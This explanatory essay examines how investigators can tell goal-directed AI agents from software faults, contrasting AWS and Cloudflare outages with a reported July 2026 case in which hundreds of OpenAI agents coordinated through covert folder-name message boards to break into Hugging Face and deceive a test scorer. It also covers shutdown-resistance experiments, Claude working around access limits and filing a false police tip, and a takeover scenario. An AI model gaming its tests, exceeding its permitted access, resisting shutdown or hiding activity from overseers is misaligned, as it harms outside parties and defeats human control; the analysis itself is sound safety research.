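METR found in OpenAI's records that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running simultaneously at about 01:30 on July 12. This explains the fall in activity after July 11, which an investigator might otherwise read as a sign that the attacker had got what it wanted. The investigators think an outside process probably shut the agents down, though they do not know why.

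The log also gave a poor idea of how many agents there were. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the forum user skybrian quotes a passage of the timeline that attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". METR later counted about 700 agents. The agents shared tools, credentials and plans, so to the victim, their work could look like that of a single intruder.

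### How the two companies made the connection

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the break-in on July 17, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, the day of the alert, agents again gained control of internal systems at OpenAI, and responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials found in the agents' files on an outside service, but Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

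According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Two unrelated intruders could have stolen the same credentials, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the server name and storage account matched too. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Without OpenAI's files, Hugging Face might have kept looking for a human attacker.

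### What the transcripts added

OpenAI then let in outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

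METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. Many agents knew the attack was out of scope. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few considered telling a person what was going on, but none did.

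These findings cover only June 26 to July 13, a period OpenAI set, and almost all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. They did not study the events of May, the renewed break-in at OpenAI on July 19, how training produced the behavior, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR says OpenAI made no unmarked cuts that mattered to the conclusions.

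Another question left out was whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and evidence of one soon appeared. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. According to the Reuters story, which Willison quotes, the agents had turned the site into a bulletin board, and some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at such activity.

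The records for the agreed period were nearly complete. METR picked 100 board messages at random, tried to find the action in the transcripts that had posted each one, and estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts ended early, and others had gaps where an agent's environment had been reset. Agents had falsified entries in a small share of the transcripts. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

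A more serious limitation was that the investigators could not run the main model again, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident and blocked all access to it, even for its own researchers. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented the most direct counterfactual tests, such as giving the model the same task with a different scorer and seeing whether it still attacked Hugging Face.

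The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. As Platformer pointed out, METR admitted that the model might have lied in its analysis. METR did not notice any lies but was not confident that it would have.

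The scale of the cooperation is fairly certain despite such errors, because the investigators could trace a board message to the agent that wrote it. The agents' goals are less certain, because that finding depends on how an AI model interpreted thousands of pages of cryptic reasoning.

### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the solutions to their test, ExploitGym. This was a reasonable inference, since the agents took private files from CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, among other things. OpenAI similarly says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR, however, concluded that most of the agents had a different goal.

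To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to attack a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that the automated scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They therefore looked for a way to deceive the scorer, and hoped that records of other test runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked.

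METR had its AI analysts classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
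| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to choose one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. They add that the two reasons are hard to separate, because an agent might have sought the records of other runs for either purpose.

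The order of events supports METR's view. If the agents had only wanted the correct flags, they should have lost interest once they could generate them, but they broke into Hugging Face two days later. They could still have been looking for full solutions, since an agent with the right flag might have wanted a legitimate-looking way of getting it. But many of the agents were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

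Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster quoted in Import AI (2026), describes the break-in as "one rather extreme branch" of a larger scheme to learn how the scorer worked and falsify evidence. This fits the board's history, which shows that before the attack the agents had put most of their effort into replacing target programs, altering logs and tampering with the scoring.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking Hugging Face, by submitting the flags they had generated.

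This makes the incident harder to classify. The agents acted on a false belief, as a confused agent does, and without that belief they might have left Hugging Face alone. But they were not confused about whether they were allowed to break in. They attacked because they expected it to help them pass, so the attack was goal-directed even though they were wrong. An observer who knew how the scorer really worked, and who judged each action by whether it brought the agents closer to passing, could easily have mistaken the attack for a malfunction.

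An outsider would have had almost no chance of guessing some agents' aims. One of the board's main organizers hoped that Hugging Face's machines were running the target programs, because agents could then swap in easier ones. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it then seemed to lose interest in the attack. This is not strong evidence of what it wanted, because its transcript ends soon afterward and it may just have run out of budget. Other agents had no clear plan and joined in the hope of finding something useful to share.

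### Reward hacking, a bad test or a step toward takeover

OpenAI regards the incident as reward hacking under unusual conditions: impossible tasks, agents that could work for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments. Its best evidence is that agents mostly discussed tasks that no model has ever solved. These are 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%), but they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board the more time they had to work.

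Reward hacking does not obviously explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. OpenAI's explanation is that its models had been trained to collaborate through an official tool and kept collaborating in settings without it. Self-interest may also have played a part. Several of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early. One agent that agreed to end its run for the group's benefit reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

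The conditions seem less exceptional than OpenAI suggests. The agents that started the first message board in May were working on ordinary tasks, not hacking tests. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the main model, and that training sometimes rewarded it. Another internal model, with different final training, was also involved in the renewed break-in of July 19.

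One could also put most of the blame on how OpenAI ran the test. It gave the agents a shared login and a shared server, turned off safeguards to measure their full ability, and let the run continue after the June 27 alert. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI believes the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

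So better arrangements could well have prevented the intrusion. But the existing arrangements only explain why the agents were able to break in, not why they chose to. Their instructions made clear that only the specified flaw counted, and many of the agents wrote that they were going beyond what they were supposed to do. Also, even if instructions can suppress a behavior, the model may still have the tendency.

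Cotra, writing in a personal capacity after the investigation, gave the most alarming interpretation. Platformer quotes Cotra as saying the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route in which AI agents first take over the company that made them. Cotra was comparing the incident with the reward hacking publicly known six months earlier, not estimating the probability of takeover. A typical case then was a single agent that edited a test or read an answer file, whereas the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together for days on projects that outlasted individual runs.

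Cotra argues that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company. They could recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to catch them, while the company handed more and more of its work to AI. Cotra expected that agents could set up such an operation within about six months. OpenAI had already slowed its most advanced development by late August while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

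The argument depends on whether future agents would want to run a hidden operation, and the evidence from July is mixed. The agents cooperated on a large scale, knowingly broke rules and did work for the group that didn't improve their own scores. But nearly everything they did was meant to get past an automated scorer, and Cotra acknowledges that they were not trying very hard to hide from people. Anyone estimating how close these agents were to running such an operation has to assume that agents willing to do all this to pass a test would do something similar to gain control of a company.

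## Does carrying on after being blocked rule out a bug?

Persistence after a block is weak evidence of a goal, because much network software automatically retries failed requests. The Netgear routers in the Wisconsin case kept sending requests for weeks because hundreds of thousands of devices contained the same bad instruction. But programs with no bad instruction can also keep up a flood if enough of them are resending requests to the same overloaded machine.

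### Retry storms

A computer system can stay broken after the cause of the breakdown has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls this a metastable failure. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or the loss of some machines, overloads the system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded. In a retry storm, clients sustain the overload by resending unanswered requests.

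*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives an example with illustrative numbers. A server that can answer 300 requests per second is receiving 280 when something slows it down. Clients that don't get an answer within a set time send their requests again. The server now receives 280 new requests and 280 repeats each second, or 560, nearly twice what it can handle. Its answers arrive after the clients have stopped waiting, so the clients keep resending. The overload continues even if the original problem lasted only seconds.

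Whether a server can get stuck like this depends on its normal load. With one retry per request, a server receiving fewer than 150 requests per second could handle every request twice, so it would recover on its own. Between 150 and 300, it works normally until something disturbs it, a state that Bronson and colleagues call "vulnerable". They argue that the root cause of a metastable failure is the feedback loop, not the trigger (quoted in Brooker 2021). An investigator who looks only at the trigger may therefore miss why the failure continued.

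*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations and finds that retries helped sustain more than half of them, making retries the most common sustaining effect. At least 4 of 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, were metastable.

This gives a rough limit on how strongly persistence suggests an attack. If at least 4 in 15 malfunctions continue after their cause is gone, the likelihood ratio for persistence cannot exceed 3.75 (15 ÷ 4), even if every attacker persists. The share among malfunctions in general is probably lower, since persistent outages are more likely to become major ones. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastable failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. But those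 large, persistent outages are also the malfunctions people are most likely to mistake for attacks.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in the company's Northern Virginia region that began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025. Two automated programs were updating the same address records, and one had fallen far behind the other. The slow program overwrote a current record with an old one, which the fast program then deleted as out of date. This left DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on, without an address.

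One of those services was EC2, which rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software holds a "lease" on each physical server and has to check the server every few minutes to keep the lease. The check depends on DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out while the database was unreachable. EC2 cannot start a new virtual machine on a server without a lease.

By 2:25 a.m. engineers had fixed the original fault by restoring the address records. The management software then tried to renew the leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and the software queued more to replace them. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. The leases were restored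 by 5:28 a.m.

The recovery caused more trouble. Because of a backlog of network updates, new virtual machines started without working connections. Automated health checks on Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic among machines, then alternated between failing and passing, so the system kept taking healthy equipment out of service and putting it back. EC2 did not work normally until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after engineers had repaired the database's address. A customer who knew only that services kept failing after Amazon had fixed them could have suspected sabotage.

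The way engineers ended the collapse suggests a test. A retry storm is sustained by the work it has already generated, so if engineers empty the queues and hold back new requests for a while, it should end and not return until something triggers another. An attacker would probably come back once the limits were lifted. This test would have wrongly pointed to an attack in the case of the Wisconsin routers, though, because they kept sending requests until they got an answer, and a pause would not have given them one.

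### Effort that depends on difficulty

OpenAI trained the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion to be highly persistent, and its agents rarely gave up on a task, so the fact that they kept going is not very informative. Which agents went beyond their instructions is more revealing. The 22% of ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. By OpenAI's figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

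A retry loop resends a request when no answer arrives. It does this whether the server is slow or will never reply, and whether the job behind the request is easy or impossible. An agent that chooses actions by their results has little reason to seek forbidden help while the permitted methods are working, and much more reason once they fail. Effort that varies with how hard an outcome is to reach is therefore stronger evidence of a goal than repetition is, because fewer faults would produce it.

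Running time is the main rival explanation. An agent that solves its task can submit the answer and stop, while one with an impossible task may run until its budget is gone. If a bug gave every agent the same small chance per hour of reaching the message board, most of the agents there would still have unsolved tasks, because they had been running longer. The link with reasoning effort has the same weakness, since OpenAI set the budgets and a bigger budget gives an agent more chances to reach the board.

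Running time alone could explain the figures only if agents with unsolved tasks ran at least 47 times as long as the others. That large a difference is possible if a solvable task takes an hour and an impossible one takes two days. The best comparison would be between agents that had run for the same number of hours on solvable and unsolvable tasks, but OpenAI's figures don't allow this comparison because they report the effects of difficulty and reasoning effort separately.

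The history of the board's founder helps a little. METR found that this agent had known for seven hours that it could create folders on the shared server before it used a folder name to ask for help. It asked after concluding that its task was impossible, because the program it was attacking discarded the output it needed. Running time explains that timing less easily, although the agent had also noticed in the meantime that other agents were using the server. OpenAI's review of training found a similar pattern, with agents especially prone to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken.

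### Agents that waited

Not all the agents persisted. When Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, one received an error code meaning that the service was temporarily unavailable. It guessed that the cause was maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait for the service to recover. Another found that an access token had expired and considered making a new one, but also decided to wait. A third posted on the message board that its token was invalid and that this line of work could not continue.

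The agent that received the error code mistook a deliberate block for a malfunction, the opposite of the mistake made by the staff at Wisconsin. Its log would have looked like that of a well-designed program backing off from a busy server, even though the agent belonged to a group that had been breaking into the company for days. Giving up is strong evidence against an attack only if attackers rarely give up, and an attacker may well stop if it expects access to return by itself or has other things to do. Investigators should therefore consider whether the block looked like an outage to the intruder, because if it did, the intruder's response is poor evidence of whether it would defy a refusal.

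### The shutdown experiments

Researchers can test persistence more directly by telling a model that they are about to stop it. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), the AI safety group Palisade Research gave models simple math problems to solve on a computer the models could control. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model could accept the shutdown and leave the remaining problems undone, or interfere with the shutdown script.

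In Palisade's initial tests, OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Palisade then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown script in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction. All these models are now well out of date.

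Critics suggested that Palisade had given the models conflicting orders, since they could not both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. Palisade responded with four increasingly clear prompts. Under a prompt to allow shutdown even with the task unfinished, OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of runs. The clearest prompt gave allowing shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's models still often disabled the shutdown script.

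Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. It often suspected that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle. In later discussion, the DeepMind side compared Gemini to an escape room player who hears a voice announce that taking the key will end the game. When the researchers wrote their own instruction telling the models that shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. When they asked the models to shut down only after finishing the problems, the models complied every time.

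The two groups' results are hard to fully reconcile. Both tried prompts that gave shutdown priority, but only Palisade still saw resistance. The wording clearly matters, but it is hard to see what is ambiguous about Palisade's clearest prompt. One reader of the DeepMind post argued that even the original instruction was clear enough, because if someone told you to let a person take your pen during a quiz, you wouldn't hide the pen. This is a fair objection to the idea that ambiguity explains everything, though someone who thought hiding the pen was the real test might well do it.

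Palisade replied that it had never favored a survival drive as the explanation and had raised it as one hypothesis among several. One of its researchers later wrote that Nanda and Palisade agreed that much of the behavior came from something like a drive to complete tasks. A reader of Palisade's post had found some support for this by changing what counted as success. The reader told models that they would earn points for the task unless a shutdown notice arrived, after which they would earn points only for shutting down. With this prompt, the models stopped resisting shutdown, and adding a warning that the model would never run again made no appreciable difference.

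Later work has not settled the matter. In 2026, University of California researchers found that models would also act to prevent other models from being shut down, according to Fortune (2026). A drive to complete their own tasks does not obviously explain this behavior.

For an investigator, the dispute is mostly about whose goal the models were pursuing. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its math problems is pursuing an outcome, even if the outcome came from the user and the instructions were muddled. The DeepMind side roughly accepted this in the discussion, saying that the results fitted a model that treats shutdown as an obstacle to its current task and gave little evidence of a general wish to survive. Another reader had asked Palisade why it called the behavior sabotage rather than a bug. Palisade replied that systems can malfunction in many ways, but few involve disabling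 a shutdown mechanism without being told to.

Gemini's puzzle theory does mean it was partly confused, but a confused agent can still act with purpose. OpenAI's agents did so when they broke into Hugging Face to fool a check that did not exist.

### Better evidence than persistence

Since both faults and attackers carry on after being blocked, investigators need to find out what makes the activity stop. An attacker may stop once it gets what it was after, as in DeepMind's experiment, where models that had finished their problems let the computer shut down, but a retry loop also stops, or at least slows down, when it gets its answer. The two are easier to tell apart if the outcome arrives by another route. A program requesting a file from one server will usually keep requesting it after someone puts a copy on the program's own machine, whereas an agent that wants the file and notices the copy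 has no reason to continue.

If activity continues after the expected outcome is reached, the investigator may just be wrong about which outcome was being pursued. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face after they had worked out the correct flags. Activity can also stop for reasons unrelated to the outcome, as it did when something shut down many of the agents on July 12.

A clear order to stop can be more informative than a technical block. A retry loop can't process a message, so a system that changes course in response to one is not a simple fault. METR describes an agent that found email credentials on a hacked machine and asked on the message board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped it. This shows that an agent may obey an order in the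 middle of a goal-directed attack, at least when the order comes from another agent.

An agent that stops when told to may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do, or it may have understood but cared more about obeying. Simple misunderstanding becomes much less likely if the agent acknowledges the order and continues. The order has to reach the agent through something it reads, and it should state that stopping takes priority over finishing the task. Otherwise, the investigator may face the same dispute as Palisade and DeepMind, but without access to the model's reasoning. If the agent doesn't reply and stays active, the investigator can conclude very little, because a broken program and an agent that never saw the message would both behave that way.

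The timing of repeated attempts can also help distinguish a retry loop from an agent's choices. The Wisconsin routers requested the time once per second until they got an answer. Other programs double the wait after each failure, waiting one second, then two, four and eight, often with a small random delay added. If the intervals in a log fit such a schedule and continue to fit it when the situation changes, a retry loop is the natural explanation. An agent's own actions tend to come at less regular intervals, because the model has to process each result before choosing the next action.

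However, agents can write programs that run on a schedule. During the intrusion, OpenAI's agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. On their own, those checks would have looked as regular as the traffic from the Wisconsin routers. The evidence of a goal was in the commands, which changed as the agents learned more about the machines they had taken over.

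## Does finding new ways around obstacles rule out a bug?

Finding a way around an obstacle doesn't rule out a bug, because engineers build many systems to change course when something fails, and other systems seem to do so by accident. Still, an intruder that changes its approach when blocked looks more purposeful than one that repeats itself. Nagel made this kind of adjustment part of his definition of a goal-directed system, and the Netgear routers that flooded the University of Wisconsin's time server did not adjust this way.

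### Faults that change course

Automatic failover is the ordinary software behavior that looks most like an agent finding a way around an obstacle. Many services have a backup server or network path, and software switches to it when the main one stops responding. If a faulty program on such a service is doing damage, blocking one path may just move the damage to another within seconds. Failover only switches to options that someone set up in advance, so investigators can check whether the new route was one of them. An agent can also use routes that nobody intended, or build one after the block.

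An overload can move from one component to the next weakest. When engineers repair a service, the requests that were waiting for it pass through all at once to the component behind it, which may then fail too. To an outsider, this can look like an attacker giving up on one target and picking another. Which component fails next is a clue, because shifting load overwhelms whichever one has too little spare capacity, while an attacker stealing data goes after the components that hold it. The clue doesn't help if the attacker only wants to cause an outage, since the weakest component is then the best target.

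Some faults come and go. For example, if one machine in a group has a bad setting, a request can fail only when that machine handles it. Engineers sometimes make a change, see the failures stop, and then see them return, as if someone had found a way around the fix.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025

All of this happened in a single day at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. According to Cloudflare's (2025) account from that day, engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. A query on that database produced a file of traits that Cloudflare's software uses to tell bots from human visitors. After the change, the query returned duplicate entries. The software normally used about 60 traits and could accept at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit and crashed the software, and by 11:28 visitors to customers' websites were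 getting error pages.

The network kept failing, recovering and failing again, though one would expect a crash like this to be constant. This happened because the query ran every five minutes on a cluster of database machines that engineers were updating gradually. It produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part of the cluster and a good file if it didn't, and each file quickly spread across the whole network.

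Cloudflare calls this "very unusual behavior for an internal error", and it led the team to suspect an attack. Then the company's status page also went down, although it ran entirely on other companies' equipment. Some of the team thought an attacker might be targeting both systems. In the internal chat, people worried that the Aisuru attacks, a recent series of very large floods of traffic, were continuing.

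The suspicion was reasonable. Two systems with nothing in common are much more likely to fail together in an attack than in a malfunction, and a fault that switches itself off and on is rare. But the status page had failed by coincidence, and the team had not thought of a half-finished update, which would have made such a fault probable. As a result, they underestimated the probability of the pattern under a malfunction when weighing the likelihood ratio.

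Cloudflare does not say which clue changed the team's mind. The engineers first investigated a storage service where the errors were most visible, and tried limiting its traffic. At 13:05 they routed that service and a login service around the crashing software. By 13:37 they were confident that the bot file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped new files from going out and successfully tested an old one. By 14:30 they had sent the old file across the network, and most traffic was flowing again. The repair was also good evidence against an attack, because replacing a file of bot traits would not have stopped a flood of hostile traffic.

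The five-minute rhythm could have helped engineers find the cause sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new file arrives within a known 30-second window of the five-minute cycle, and that engineers see the network change state six times, each time within that window. If an attacker were causing the changes at random moments, the chance of all six falling in the window would be one in a million (0.1⁶). An attacker might use a timer, but an outsider would be unlikely to match the company's internal schedule. The rhythm also faded, as it would if an update were still in progress. As engineers updated more of the cluster, good files became rarer, until every file was bad and the failure was constant.

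The same fault also had different effects in different places. Instead of crashing, an older version of the software gave every visitor the score of a bot, so customers who had chosen to block bots would have turned real people away. The services that engineers moved to the older version at 13:05 therefore still had some trouble, but less. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded Cloudflare's customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30. An outside observer would have seen the network recover and a different service fail ten minutes later.

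### New channels and routes at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents adapted in ways that none of these faults would explain. When engineers rebuilt the Artifactory server, they also removed the shared login from new runs and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. OpenAI records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server on July 6. By July 8, agents were again reaching the internet and leaving each other messages.

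The agents had left messages in text files on the old server, but on the new one they put the text in folder names. According to METR, creating folders required only the minimal permissions that agents needed to install software packages, which OpenAI could not easily take away. Nobody had set up folder names as a backup way to communicate, so this was not failover. The behavior also doesn't seem to have depended on one unusual run, because agents had set up another board about five hours before the main one. However, the founder of the main board may have seen the earlier one.

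The next night, an agent gained full control of the machine that ran its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got online by sending its requests through Artifactory, which had internet access.

This looks like the rat in the maze going around a blocked passage. But other agents had been relaying requests through Artifactory since that morning, so this one may have learned of the detour from the message board. Even if it did, the detour is evidence of a goal, because the agent picked a method that led to the place it had just failed to reach. The detour is weaker evidence that the agent could have worked out the route alone.

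### Planning or habit

Apparent planning can also be a habit that training has reinforced. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that agents probed off-limits infrastructure more often as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time stamp, but its interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time from there. It received a reward, as did other agents for similar behavior.

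OpenAI also found that agents in training occasionally improvised ways to communicate when their official collaboration tool was turned off. Some left notes on shared systems as reminders to themselves or to test the system. Others found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and started using the system to collaborate. OpenAI illustrates this with a made-up message in which an agent asks for a test answer in the text of a web address, much like putting messages in folder names. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about level during training, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

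So the model had probably practiced something like this before July. That weakens the evidence for planning, because a model can repeat a habit even where it serves no purpose. The CoinRun player ran to the end of the level even when the coin was right in front of it. If OpenAI's agents had left notes for each other whether or not they needed anything, the notes would be weak evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve.

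But the agents' behavior depended on their circumstances. In training they probed most when their normal tools were missing, and the founder of the main board asked for help only after deciding its task was impossible. The rebuilt server also required new methods. Most plausibly, training gave the model the general idea of using shared systems to get help, and the agents worked out the details as they went.

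One could test this by giving agents everything they need and leaving a shared server open to them. Agents that plan would have little reason to use the server, while agents acting from habit would probably leave notes on it anyway.

### Claude's workarounds

Anthropic found similar behavior in its own model, Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, or got data that a website restricted to people who had paid or had an access token. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and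 considers them much less severe than earlier incidents in which Claude broke into real companies' systems. It still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The link-shortening cases are good evidence that Claude was pursuing a goal, because it changed its method while presumably seeking the same result. They are poor evidence that it knew it was breaking a rule. A limit in a tool may be a safety measure or just a quirk of the software, and an agent that takes it for a quirk may work around it in good faith, whereas a fee is harder to misunderstand.

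In the review's most widely reported case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip without using a workaround. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the model was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performing them. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police said the tip had been flagged as spam and never investigated, and called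 the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Claude was probably not trying to mislead the police with the false tip. It had come to the page by chance, and on a page with a hotel inquiry form it would presumably have made up an inquiry. More likely, it was carrying out its assigned task and failed to consider what a false tip would mean to the people who received it. A detective who saw only the tip might have suspected a hoaxer or someone trying to mislead the investigation. Language models write fluent, purposeful prose even when they are confused, so the content of a message can suggest an intention that the agent never had.

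### Why varied attempts prove little

An AI agent's actions can make a malfunction look like an attack. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it may respond differently each time it faces the same situation. After a failure, it also reads the error message before its next attempt, which can change what it tries. An agent that can't find a file because it was given the wrong filename might search other folders, install a program, change some permissions and restart a service. In a log, this could easily look like an intruder testing one defense after another.

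At Wisconsin, varied attempts would have been strong evidence of an attacker, because the routers could send only one kind of request. At Hugging Face, varied attempts helped distinguish the intruder from a simple script. But they do little to distinguish a purposeful AI agent from a confused one, because both vary what they do.

*The Hot Mess of AI* shows how large this variation can be. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time researchers asked it the same question about being disconnected. For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a task's tests the model's code passed on each run, then used those results to calculate incoherence, the share of error due to variance.

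Suppose a task has three tests. One agent always fails the first, fails the second half the time and always passes the third. Another agent fails each test half the time. Both fail an average of 1.5 tests per run, but their errors divide differently:

| | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Second agent | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

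The first agent has a steady problem that someone could look for, while the second is mostly unpredictable.

Task difficulty, which could both lengthen runs and scatter mistakes, does not fully explain the link between longer runs and more incoherent failures. When the researchers divided the runs of each task into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

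Making models bigger did not reliably reduce incoherence. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence, as did combining several attempts. Hägele and colleagues predict that AI failures will sometimes look like industrial accidents and less often involve consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

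The attack on Hugging Face seems to contradict this prediction, since hundreds of agents worked toward similar ends over very long runs. But the paper studied models working alone, while OpenAI's agents could read each other's results and correct each other's mistakes. The message board may have made them more consistent, much as combining several attempts does. The paper also predicts that reward hacking will become a relatively more important problem, which fits what happened in July.

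A more basic difficulty is that incoherence measures how regularly a failure recurs, not whether it had a purpose. For any yes-or-no outcome, it equals one minus the failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. If each of those runs counts as 1 and every other run as 0, the total error is 0.21, of which 0.17 is variance, and the incoherence is 0.79. Although that score suggests the failures were mostly random, it reflects only how often they occurred. A burglar who broke into one in every five houses on a street would score 0.80, even if he planned each break-in carefully.

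A developer trying to reproduce such behavior could easily miss it. If the true rate is nine in 43, there is about a 31% chance that five reruns would show nothing unusual, and it would take 13 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

### Different routes to one outcome

A more useful test is to compare the variation in an agent's methods with the variation in its results. A confused agent tends to vary in both. If the methods vary but the results stay the same, something is probably selecting the methods for their results.

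| Routes | Outcomes | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | A fixed fault, or a goal with one easy route |
| Same | Different | A fixed fault whose effects depend on where it occurs, as at Cloudflare |
| Different | Different | A confused agent |
| Different | Same | A goal, or an outcome that many routes lead to anyway |

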